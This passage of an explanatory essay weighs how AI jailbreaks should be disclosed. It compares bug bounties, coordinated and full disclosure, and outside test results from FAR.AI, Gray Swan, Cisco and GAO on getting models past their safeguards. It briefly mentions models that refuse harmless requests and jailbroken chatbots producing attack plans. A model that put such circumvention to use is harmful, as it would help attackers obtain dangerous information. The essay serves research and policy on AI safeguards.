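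The separate access, unlike an exemption for ordinary accounts, lets Anthropic identify participants' traffic. They can attack the safeguards hundreds of times while Anthropic goes on closing other accounts that behave the same way. Anthropic also uses the program to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks, which it could not do if an exemption excluded testers from monitoring.

The standard for success can be high. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic gave 183 active participants a list of ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. A technique that worked on nine would not have qualified, though it might still have been very useful to an attacker.

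In return, participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the program exists and that they take part in it, but they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after the company has fixed it. They also may not disclose the test questions, the details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. Anthropic can keep and publish whatever they submit, with no time limit.

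People outside the program can still report what they find. Anyone can use Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form to submit a universal jailbreak that draws out information about biological threats. For cybersecurity, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. The program's announcement mentions neither payment nor confidentiality. An invitation to submit jailbreaks arguably gives people permission to look for them, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly, and a cautious tester would want it in writing.

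OpenAI designed its public Safety Bug Bounty around other risks. OpenAI (2026) asks for cases in which an attacker's text takes over another user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also asks for reports of agents that take forbidden actions on its own website at scale, and of leaks of proprietary information. It accepts reports of ways to evade suspensions and bans too, which suggests that it regards account enforcement as part of its defenses.

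OpenAI handles jailbreaks in occasional private campaigns rather than in its public program. One such campaign covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The public program may also reward other flaws that directly harm users and have a specific fix. The announcement gives no reward amounts and no rules on publication. For security incidents, OpenAI requires people to share information "unconditionally", which seems to rule out attaching a publication deadline to a report.

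Anthropic has separate programs for people who want the model's help more than they want to test it. Through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, eligible users can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A vaccine researcher whose questions keep triggering the biology classifier can apply instead of using a jailbreak, which weakens one excuse for bypassing safeguards. The programs do little for outside testing, because users with adjusted safeguards no longer face the ones that protect the public.

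### Who picks the testers

These channels let the company control the testing of its own models, which is the conflict of interest that supporters of a safe harbor object to. In the biology bounty, Anthropic chooses the participants, writes the questions, grades the answers at its sole discretion and decides what anyone may publish. If the testers found that the safeguards were much weaker than Anthropic believed, the public might never find out.

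Providers can reply that they don't rely on bounties alone. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, among the organizations that have tested its models. A company would find it hard to dismiss a bad result from a government institute, and these institutes have their own reputations to protect. But they too test by agreement with the provider, which can refuse unless a law requires it to cooperate.

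Providers have practical reasons to choose who takes part. Anthropic wrote in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it kept the program invite-only so that it could give timely feedback. A company with a small review team may do more good by responding properly to 50 skilled testers than by accepting thousands of reports that go unread. This justifies limiting the number of testers, although an independent body could choose the 50 just as well.

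Providers have some outside support on the scope of testing. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Scale AI, argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that the many academic papers on red teaming do not collectively focus on the right problems. They want red teaming to prioritize realistic threats, and to put tests against clear product safety specifications ahead of tests for abstract social biases or ethical principles. A provider is well placed to direct such work because it wrote the specification and can see how people actually misuse its product. But a test against that specification can't reveal a harm the provider forgot to include, and outsiders with different concerns are more likely to notice one.

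Confidentiality is easiest to defend before a fix, when publishing a jailbreak would give it to attackers. On Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest score for how easily attackers could obtain it. Even after a fix, the same technique may work on another company's model, so some further delay is reasonable. An indefinite ban on publishing is much harder to justify. The layered-defense argument gives providers a reason to control who attacks a live system, including by closing accounts, but not a reason to keep testers silent about a weakness that no longer exists.

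## Three views on who should be told of a flaw

Bounty hunters accept the company's rules on who is told of a finding, but an uninvited outsider has to decide for herself whom to tell. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which took up Kuszmar's report, describes this decision in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

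People who find flaws disagree about whom to tell and when. Supporters of coordinated disclosure tell the affected company privately and publish after a fix or an agreed period. Supporters of full disclosure publish everything immediately, so the company, its users and any attackers learn of the flaw on the same day. Others would tell only the company or a government body and never publish the method, which might be called private reporting. All three views predate chatbots and come from software security, where the company responsible for a product is called the vendor.

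### The quarrel in software security

CERT/CC has passed reports from finders to vendors since 1988. In the 1990s, finders who had lost patience with vendors began posting full details of flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. Vendors complained that this helped criminals attack customers before they could protect themselves. The finders replied that vendors ignored private reports and fixed only the flaws that embarrassed them.

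In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a compromise to Bugtraq's readers. It would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not the vendor had a fix (CERT/CC, 2000). Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, the programs that show how to attack a flaw.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day default for publishing a flaw. The center may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It publishes unfixed flaws because it says it has found that finders without a responsible channel for publication often feel they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act.

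Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that the team angered some vendors by publishing flaws in Apple and Microsoft products when the companies missed the deadline, and then added a short grace period. The team changed its rule again in 2020, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*. Willis (2021, 2025) announced two more changes, and Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* set out the current rule on November 13, 2026.

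| From | When Project Zero publishes the details | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | After 90 days, or up to 14 days later if the vendor has scheduled a fix | To avoid publishing just before a planned fix |
| January 2020 | After 90 days, even if the fix comes sooner | To get more thorough fixes and have more users install them |
| 2021 | 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline, otherwise at 90 days | To give users time to install the fix |
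| July 2025 | As in 2021, but the team announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw | To alert companies that build the affected software into their own products |
| November 2026 | After 90 days, fixed or not; after 60 from February 2, 2027, and after 30 from January 3, 2028 | To speed up fixes now that AI helps attackers find flaws |

International standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), which ISO confirmed in 2024, sets requirements and recommendations for vendors on disclosure. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111 from 2019, covers how to process a report and fix the flaw. A committee is revising ISO/IEC 30111 under the draft title "Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes" (Institute for Standardization of Serbia, *ISO/IEC WD 30111*), so the new edition may also cover some aspects of disclosure.

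Governments have mostly backed coordinated disclosure. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued joint guidance for companies, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. European law will require manufacturers of many digital products to have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027.

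### From report to credit

Coordinated disclosure begins with a report to someone who can fix the flaw, which gives the vendor a head start on attackers. Organizations differ on who else should know at this stage. Project Zero usually refuses to tell other affected companies, because it has seen such sharing cause leaks and slow fixes. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. It also gives the vendor the finder's name unless the finder asks it not to, which matters to a tester worried about her account.

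The vendor should then acknowledge the report. Until it does, the finder can't tell whether the company is slow or has lost her message, and she may start contacting other people, as Kuszmar did. Under CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, a vendor can't delay the start of the 45 days by staying silent, because they run from the center's first attempt to contact it.

Verification comes next, so that engineers don't work on flaws that don't exist. CERT/CC tries to verify a report before it contacts the vendor, and it turns away some valid reports because they are minor or it lacks the staff. Vendors sometimes reject a report at this stage. If a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't fix something, the team immediately publishes the details and its assessment of the vendor's response. A vendor that wants to keep the details private therefore has to accept that there is something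 to fix.

Both sides keep the details private while the vendor works on the fix. This period, called the embargo, protects users who have no other defense. It can last a long time even when the vendor works quickly. If the flaw is in a phone's chip, the chip maker has to write a fix, the phone maker has to build it into an update, and the owner has to install that update. Willis found that the delay between the chip maker and the phone maker significantly lengthened the process.

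Publication lets users find out whether they are protected and lets other researchers check the fix. Vendors of similar products can look for the same mistake in their own. CERT/CC also publishes the vendor's side if the vendor disagrees with its assessment. The finder gets public credit, which rewards her for waiting instead of posting the flaw for attention or selling it.

Once CERT/CC took on Kuszmar's finding, it followed the standard timetable, notifying OpenAI on December 16, 2024, and publishing 45 days later. In the public note, Cullen (2025) credits Kuszmar and reports that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, but does not describe what OpenAI changed. The note quotes a spokesperson thanking Kuszmar, but its section for a formal vendor statement is empty and it lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown".

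### Why finders set deadlines

For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for this older approach, while CERT/CC uses the term for a process that includes a deadline.

The delays made sense for the vendors. Fixing a flaw immediately takes engineers away from other work. While the flaw is secret, the harm from waiting falls mainly on users, who can't complain or switch products because they don't know about it. A publication date means that waiting can hurt the vendor too, because if it misses the date, its customers will find out that it knew about the flaw for months and left them exposed.

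The deadline only works if the vendor believes it will be enforced. By July 2025, Google had extended it in 10 of 2,103 Project Zero cases, not counting the standard grace period. One of those extensions was for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that the team kept private for 216 days.

Deadlines also limit how long attackers have to find the same flaw themselves. If the chance that they find it is 5 percent each month, the risk is about 14 percent over three months and 46 percent over a year. If AI tools raised the monthly chance to 20 percent, a three-month embargo would carry a 49 percent risk, and the vendor would have to fix the flaw within a month to keep the risk to 20 percent.

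These numbers are invented, but Silvanovich makes the same argument for shortening Project Zero's deadline. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers have similar tools. She also wants a rule that software can apply, because the team can no longer negotiate over every report.

A deadline that is too short exposes users before a fix exists. CERT/CC considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organization and doubts that a shorter one would help. When Project Zero consulted vendors about its new rule, they said that engineers might fix flaws with deadlines before more serious ones without them, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the date might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore reducing the period in stages.

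Judging by the team's records, most vendors can meet a 90-day deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the two-week grace period, so the team published only 60 without a fix. The team also reports that one vendor became 40 percent faster over seven years and that another doubled how often it released security updates.

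This is good evidence that vendors respond to deadlines, but Project Zero is assessing its own policy, and it acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of other people's. Vendors may therefore have gained some of the speed by delaying fixes for finders who set no deadline. The new rule is also harsher than those figures suggest, because it removes the grace period. If vendors had worked at the same pace under the new rule, about 15 percent of the flaws would have become public before a fix, even with a 90-day deadline.

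Project Zero has long argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little harm. Most attacks on well-defended software combine several flaws, and the team usually publishes one. An attacker who could build the rest of the attack could probably manage without the team's help. This argument was more convincing when that work was slow. Silvanovich now writes that attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, but concedes that delaying publication still has some short-term benefit.

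### The case for publishing jailbreaks at once

The best-known advocate of publishing jailbreaks openly is a pseudonymous tester called Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024. Pliny had posted a jailbreak for it by 2:29 p.m., according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024).

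In the interview, Pliny describes this kind of public testing as a service to companies that helps "do their job for them". The companies learn of the weakness as soon as everyone else does, at no cost. The public also learns what the models can really do. Pliny considers content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors", and if that is right, people who rely on them ought to know. Pliny adds that jailbreaks have harmless uses, such as writing songs or getting a model to analyze medical information.

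Pliny also claimed that no company had ever fully fixed one of these jailbreaks, because a few retries or a changed word would make them work again. This is a serious challenge to coordinated disclosure, which relies on an embargo to protect users while a fix is on the way and attackers don't yet have the method. If no lasting fix is coming, the embargo gives the company a period of secrecy but does very little to protect users.

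Another argument for publishing test data is that more people can learn from it. Pliny helps lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers that turns down work if it can't publish the data. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI*, Pliny and a colleague known as John V explain why Pliny stayed out of a $30,000 Anthropic challenge. They complained of technical faults and changing goals, and they wanted the data made public. When hundreds of people attack a company's safeguards under a confidentiality agreement, the company can study every attempt, but university researchers and smaller developers can do so only if the data is published.

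The main objection to publication is that readers may be able to use a jailbreak without further work. Until OpenAI blocked Pliny's prompt, anyone could copy it into ChatGPT. A criminal who reads a Project Zero report usually still has to build an attack. Pliny's claim about fixes also counts against publication, because a jailbreak that companies can't fully fix stays useful to criminals for longer.

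AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls for disclosure rules like those in software security. It cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. The reports don't establish that either group learned its methods from public posts, but they make it hard to assume that only researchers and hobbyists will read a published jailbreak.

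Whether to publish a jailbreak in full depends largely on what it produces. If it gets a chatbot to write explicit lyrics, immediate publication does little damage and may embarrass the company into explaining its rules. If it produces usable instructions for a weapon, a tester can warn the public by reporting the result without the prompt. Other researchers would lose data that Pliny wants them to have, but that loss seems acceptable in such a case.

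### The case for keeping the method private

Supporters of private reporting can also question whether anyone should publish a dangerous method at all. Details of a flaw in software on someone's own computer may help them protect it, but a ChatGPT user can't repair ChatGPT and has no use for a prompt that gets bomb-making instructions out of it. In their view, the provider needs the prompt, and a government may need it too if other companies' models are vulnerable, but everyone else only needs to know that the problem existed.

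France gives some legal support to this approach. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, a 2016 law protects people who report vulnerabilities in good faith, provided they report only to the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. A finder who also publishes the flaw is therefore not protected.

A government can collect reports of flaws without keeping them secret. In 2026 the United States set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks software flaws found with AI and removes duplicate reports. It passes the flaws on for coordinated disclosure through a platform at Carnegie Mellon, which houses CERT/CC, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

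If a flaw stays secret permanently, the provider loses little by postponing the fix, which is the problem deadlines were meant to solve. Outsiders also can't check whether the provider fixed it. A government could press the provider instead, but only if it takes an interest, which US agencies did not in Kuszmar's case. A government might also prefer to leave a flaw unfixed so that it can use it for intelligence work.

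A finder can avoid some of this by setting a deadline for announcing the flaw while holding back the dangerous details. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a policy along these lines, its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, in August 2026. When Transluce finds a security vulnerability, it generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. They can agree to a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but decides case by case whether to warn developers about behavior such as flattery or manipulation.

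Transluce may withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially if nobody can fix the flaw, as can happen with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It also reserves the right not to notify developers in advance if they offer no safe harbor or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers, for example by banning testers who report flaws.

### OpenAI as finder and as recipient

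AI companies now find flaws in other people's software as well as receiving reports about their own. OpenAI published rules for this work in June 2025. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) cites the growing abilities of AI systems as the reason for the timing.

The September version of OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers both commercial and open-source software. A security engineer reviews each finding before OpenAI reports it privately to the vendor. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing and doesn't commit to a timetable. Unlike Project Zero, it can give a struggling volunteer project as long as it needs, but it has no fixed deadline to point to if a vendor stalls.

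OpenAI may publish without the vendor's consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached, doesn't respond, or hasn't acted diligently, or if the two disagree about how serious the flaw is. It may also publish to protect the public interest, or its own rights and property. It can inform CERT/CC or a government agency instead of the vendor, and it reserves the right to depart from the whole policy.

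OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected product and, if so, alerts the relevant teams. This is sensible security practice, but it gives OpenAI a warning that the vendor's other customers don't get. Project Zero, by contrast, withholds its reports about other companies' products from most of Google until publication.

People who test OpenAI's products get less freedom. OpenAI directs them to a policy on how to request authorization for testing. In its *CVE assignment policy*, OpenAI promises to keep reports confidential. It will work out a publication date with the finder, but only once it has a fix or "sufficient mitigation". OpenAI also generally won't reserve a CVE ID, the number that identifies a flaw in public databases, for problems on its own servers. Because ChatGPT runs on those servers, many of its flaws would have no such public record.

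The difference over permission is defensible. OpenAI can examine a copy of open-source code on its own computers without disturbing anyone, whereas a ChatGPT tester sends forbidden requests to a live service. The difference over timing is harder to justify. If OpenAI had found the flaw and met the same silence as Kuszmar, its own policy would have allowed it to publish.

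## Do outside testers find what companies miss?

Several groups have usually attacked a model before it reaches the public, including the provider's staff and contractors and sometimes government testers, who get far better access than the public does. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute test models with no guardrails and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. Rozen and Godoy report in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the US government's own program for testing unreleased models now includes those three companies.

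An outsider with an ordinary account starts later than the company's own testers and sees less, but she may still find a flaw that everyone else missed. She can also publish a comparison of several companies' models on the same test, or check whether a provider's safeguards work as claimed in the deployed product. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence, though supporters of outside testing often treat them as one. A comparison can be useful even if every company already knew its own weaknesses. Telling only the provider about a new flaw can also be useful.

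### FAR.AI's test of four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report on how the flagship models of four companies responded to the same attacks. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

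They also wrote 360 dangerous requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they filtered the attacks in three rounds. An attack passed the first round if it worked on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and the second if it worked on at least half of another 24. In the third, they tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of them.

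| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The counts are probably too low, because when the researchers checked 600 answers by hand, their automated graders had missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2 percent of the failures as successes. Test conditions differed slightly between models, but not in a way that could explain such a large gap.

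If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even a success rate of 0.1 percent would mean that over 100,000 combinations work. FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt after seeing how the last one failed. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that his team can still find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended models, but that it takes weeks.

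This is strong evidence that safeguards differ between companies, but much weaker evidence that outsiders find flaws the companies don't know about. FAR.AI says in its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that every weakness belongs to "a known class of attack that already has a defense". Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, may have known about these weaknesses and put other work first. The biology results give this explanation some support. FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreak of Grok 4.5, although the expert's attacks had produced ten against Grok 4.3. Gleave guesses that companies began with biology and never gave the other weapons high enough priority.

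### What happened after the FAR.AI results

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy of the report before publishing it, so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. There is no clear public evidence that any of them changed a safeguard in response. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but its published report covers the models of July 2026, and all four companies have since released newer ones.

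Rankings by F5, which sells security products, suggest that SpaceXAI's models have improved. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Fable 5 entered its ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's result. A later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 High third. SpaceXAI may have been reacting to bad publicity, or may have planned the work long before. Gleave estimates that companies need about a year to make new safeguards reliable, so a quick response to one July report is less likely to be the whole explanation.

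Companies also disagree about what deserves a fix. Gleave says his team reported the same kind of universal jailbreak to two developers, and one treated it as an emergency while the other said it was "not on our roadmap". A company may therefore not act on an outsider's finding even when it is correct, new and, by the outsider's standards, serious.

### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, holds public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which company made them. Its researchers test models with the attacks that participants discover. They also write benchmarks and keep the questions private so that no one can train a model on them.

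Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results in 78 reports, one for each model release. Since September 2024, the company has run 19 competitions covering 147 models and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and about a quarter of them broke a model at least once. The hardest model to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, where 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 percent.

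Small differences in these rates can matter to a persistent attacker. On Gray Swan's chemical weapons benchmark, 1.4 percent of attempts succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have about a 25 percent chance of producing at least one success against Astra and about 69 percent against Neon.

Gray Swan has a financial interest in its test results. Its *Research-First AI Security* advertises testing and protective software to the "frontier labs" and to businesses that use their models. Some of the companies it ranks may therefore be its customers, and alarming results could help it sell protection to others. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, and keeping models anonymous during competitions at least stops participants from going easier on a favorite. FAR.AI also does red teaming for AI companies,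 so neither group is as independent as a university laboratory without industry funding.

Rankings of jailbreak resistance can also reward a company for making its model refuse almost everything, including a student's question about how vaccines work. The index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is meant to prevent this by measuring whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

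Despite these reservations, there is a good case for public comparison. FAR.AI, F5 and Gray Swan use different attacks and scoring, but all find large gaps between models. A business choosing a chatbot could not learn this from the providers' own reports, because each provider mostly compares its new model with its old one.

### Checking what providers claim

Providers publish safety results with each release, and outside tests can show what those results leave out. Cisco compared attacks in a single message, which providers often use in their safety reports, with attacks spread over a longer conversation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.7 percent of the single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7 percent of the longer ones. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 18.1 to 73.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude models showed the smallest increases.

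A reader who saw only the 2.7 percent would have badly underestimated what a patient attacker could do, though that doesn't mean the providers' figures were false. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a company could look better or worse than a rival depending on which test's results it published.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It acted much as an uninvited outsider would, unlike the government institutes that test by agreement. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that, after GAO got past the safeguards, each chatbot produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

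Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's test a few months before newer models from the same companies passed FAR.AI's. The newer models may be better defended, but the tests also had different criteria. GAO needed one usable plan, while FAR.AI required a jailbreak to work on at least 54 of 72 requests. A provider can therefore truthfully say that nobody has found a universal jailbreak of its model, even if the model might still help someone plan a particular attack.

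Invited evaluators can check claims too, but the provider sets the terms. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will provide meaningful oversight. The Cisco and GAO results matter here mainly because the AI companies did not choose which ones the public would see.

### What became of earlier discoveries

In the best-known outside discovery about jailbreaks, Andy Zou and five other researchers found in 2023 that attacks developed on a model whose inner workings they could examine often worked on commercial chatbots that they could only send messages to. Keeping a model private was therefore not reliable protection. One flaw could also affect several companies at once, and none of them would learn the full extent of the problem by testing only its own product.

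Gleave says these attacks now transfer less well because companies train their models in increasingly different ways. Attackers have partly replaced transferred attacks with adaptive ones that work directly on the commercial model. The original research had a lasting effect on outside testing, since Gray Swan's founders trace their company to early work on finding vulnerabilities in language models.

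Other discoveries have led to specific changes. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says that its testing and private reports in 2025 led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. FAR.AI also worked with OpenAI, so this doesn't clearly show what uninvited testers can achieve. After Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of tests. F5's *Adversarial Tales* reports that the classifier also flags some legitimate coding requests.

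Companies sometimes leave publicly known flaws unfixed. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and found that a published jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's report, found that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards at least 98 percent of the time in every domain tested. Outsiders had already found the flaw, but the company was unwilling or unable to fix it.

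These cases show that outside testers sometimes find problems that providers have missed, as researchers did in 2023 when they got ChatGPT to reveal training data. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember the discoveries that made news, and testers rarely report work that found nothing.

### Reasons to expect less from outsiders

Fable 5 is the best example for skeptics who doubt that outside testers find what companies miss. *Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak*, on the technology blog Black & White Path, repeats Anthropic's claim that bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the model before its June 2026 release without finding a universal jailbreak. A month later, FAR.AI made 1,500 attacks and didn't find one either. Someone searching for a single weekend would probably also have failed.

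But the bounty hunters were outsiders too. Their 1,000 hours of testing suggest that a provider can get much of the benefit of outside skill through a program it controls. This weakens the case for uninvited testing, but not for outside testing in general. Such a program works best for finding flaws, but it works badly for comparing companies or checking their claims, because a tester bound by a confidentiality agreement can't publish what she found, and one company's program doesn't cover its rivals.

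Fable 5 still had jailbreaks after the 1,000 hours. 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty program for AI flaws and sells testing tools, tries its catalog of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and only 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished, so the count of 11 could have risen. Hall doesn't say that any of the 11 were universal, or how serious they were, so both companies may be right. The falling numbers suggest that Anthropic has closed many known weaknesses, whoever found them first.

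Duplicates are another reason for caution. In Gray Swan's November competition, 1,179 people produced 157,308 successful attacks, or about 133 each. Many must be small variations on the same idea. If a provider received each as a separate report, its staff would have to sort through them to find a much smaller number of distinct problems, and might miss an important one.

A successful jailbreak may also be useless to an attacker. FAR.AI checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but not that they were correct. Gleave describes an experiment in which ETH Zurich researchers trained models to refuse math questions and then jailbroke them. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 92 percent, so a jailbroken chatbot might confidently give a would-be poisoner a recipe that doesn't work. But providers can't rely on this effect, because Gleave also cites more recent Anthropic research that found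 almost no loss of ability in some newer models, and GAO says it verified that the plans it obtained were feasible.

### The records that would settle it

Good evidence already supports public comparison and independent checks. The most useful evidence on the discovery of unknown flaws is in providers' records. A provider could publish a table of every confirmed flaw, showing whether staff, a contractor, a government tester, a bounty hunter or an uninvited outsider reported it. The table would also need to give each flaw's severity, the dates of the report and the fix, and whether the provider already knew about it. It could leave out the methods.

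Bans on testing by uninvited outsiders would be hard to defend on safety grounds if those outsiders reported a third of the serious flaws that were new to the provider. The provider would have a much stronger case for relying on invited testers if uninvited outsiders reported only one in a hundred of those flaws and most of their reports repeated what bounty hunters had sent in. The comparison would also have to account for hours spent testing, because a group that puts in ten times as many hours should find more.

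Companies would need a common scale for severity, or each could make its record look better by rating embarrassing reports as minor. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed one based on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

The overlap between groups could also give a rough estimate of how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose a provider's staff find 40 serious flaws in a model and outsiders working separately find 20, with 10 on both lists. The staff found half of the outsiders' flaws, so they have probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 80 (40 × 20 ÷ 10). The two groups together found 50, so about 30 remain undiscovered. If 18 of the outsiders' 20 had been on the staff's list, the same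 calculation would give a total of about 44, and the outsiders would have added only two.

Both groups would have to test the same version of the model, because outsiders can't find a flaw that the provider has already fixed. The estimate would also tend to be too low, since both groups would find the easiest flaws first.

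## Can an AI flaw be reported and fixed like a software bug?

With ordinary software, people can usually agree on whether a bug is fixed. The finder sends the company an input that makes the program malfunction, an engineer changes the faulty code, and the finder and engineer both try the input again. The embargo and deadline in coordinated disclosure rely on being able to confirm a fix this way.

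A language model has no faulty line of code to change. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that machine learning models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. Fixing a flaw may require retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Cattell and colleagues still wanted to keep coordinated disclosure and adapt it to AI.

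### Flaws that appear only some of the time

The same prompt can get a forbidden answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that success rates also vary between repeated trials because the automated judges score answers inconsistently. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that five, including Meta, gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI flaws.

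Suppose a jailbreak works on 30 percent of attempts. An engineer who tries it once has a 70 percent chance of seeing a refusal, and may close the report as a mistake. After ten tries, the chance of seeing only refusals is under 3 percent. A useful report therefore has to state how many attempts the tester made and how many succeeded.

Confirming a fix takes many more attempts. To be about 95 percent confident that the jailbreak now works less than 1 percent of the time, someone has to try it roughly 300 times without success. A provider can easily do that. An outside tester would have to send 300 forbidden requests from an account that the provider might close, so she mostly has to rely on the provider's word that the fix works.

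Testers can also exaggerate a flaw without meaning to. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of four generations of Google's Gemma models, found that counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as harmful overstated the rate of harmful answers by a factor of two to three.

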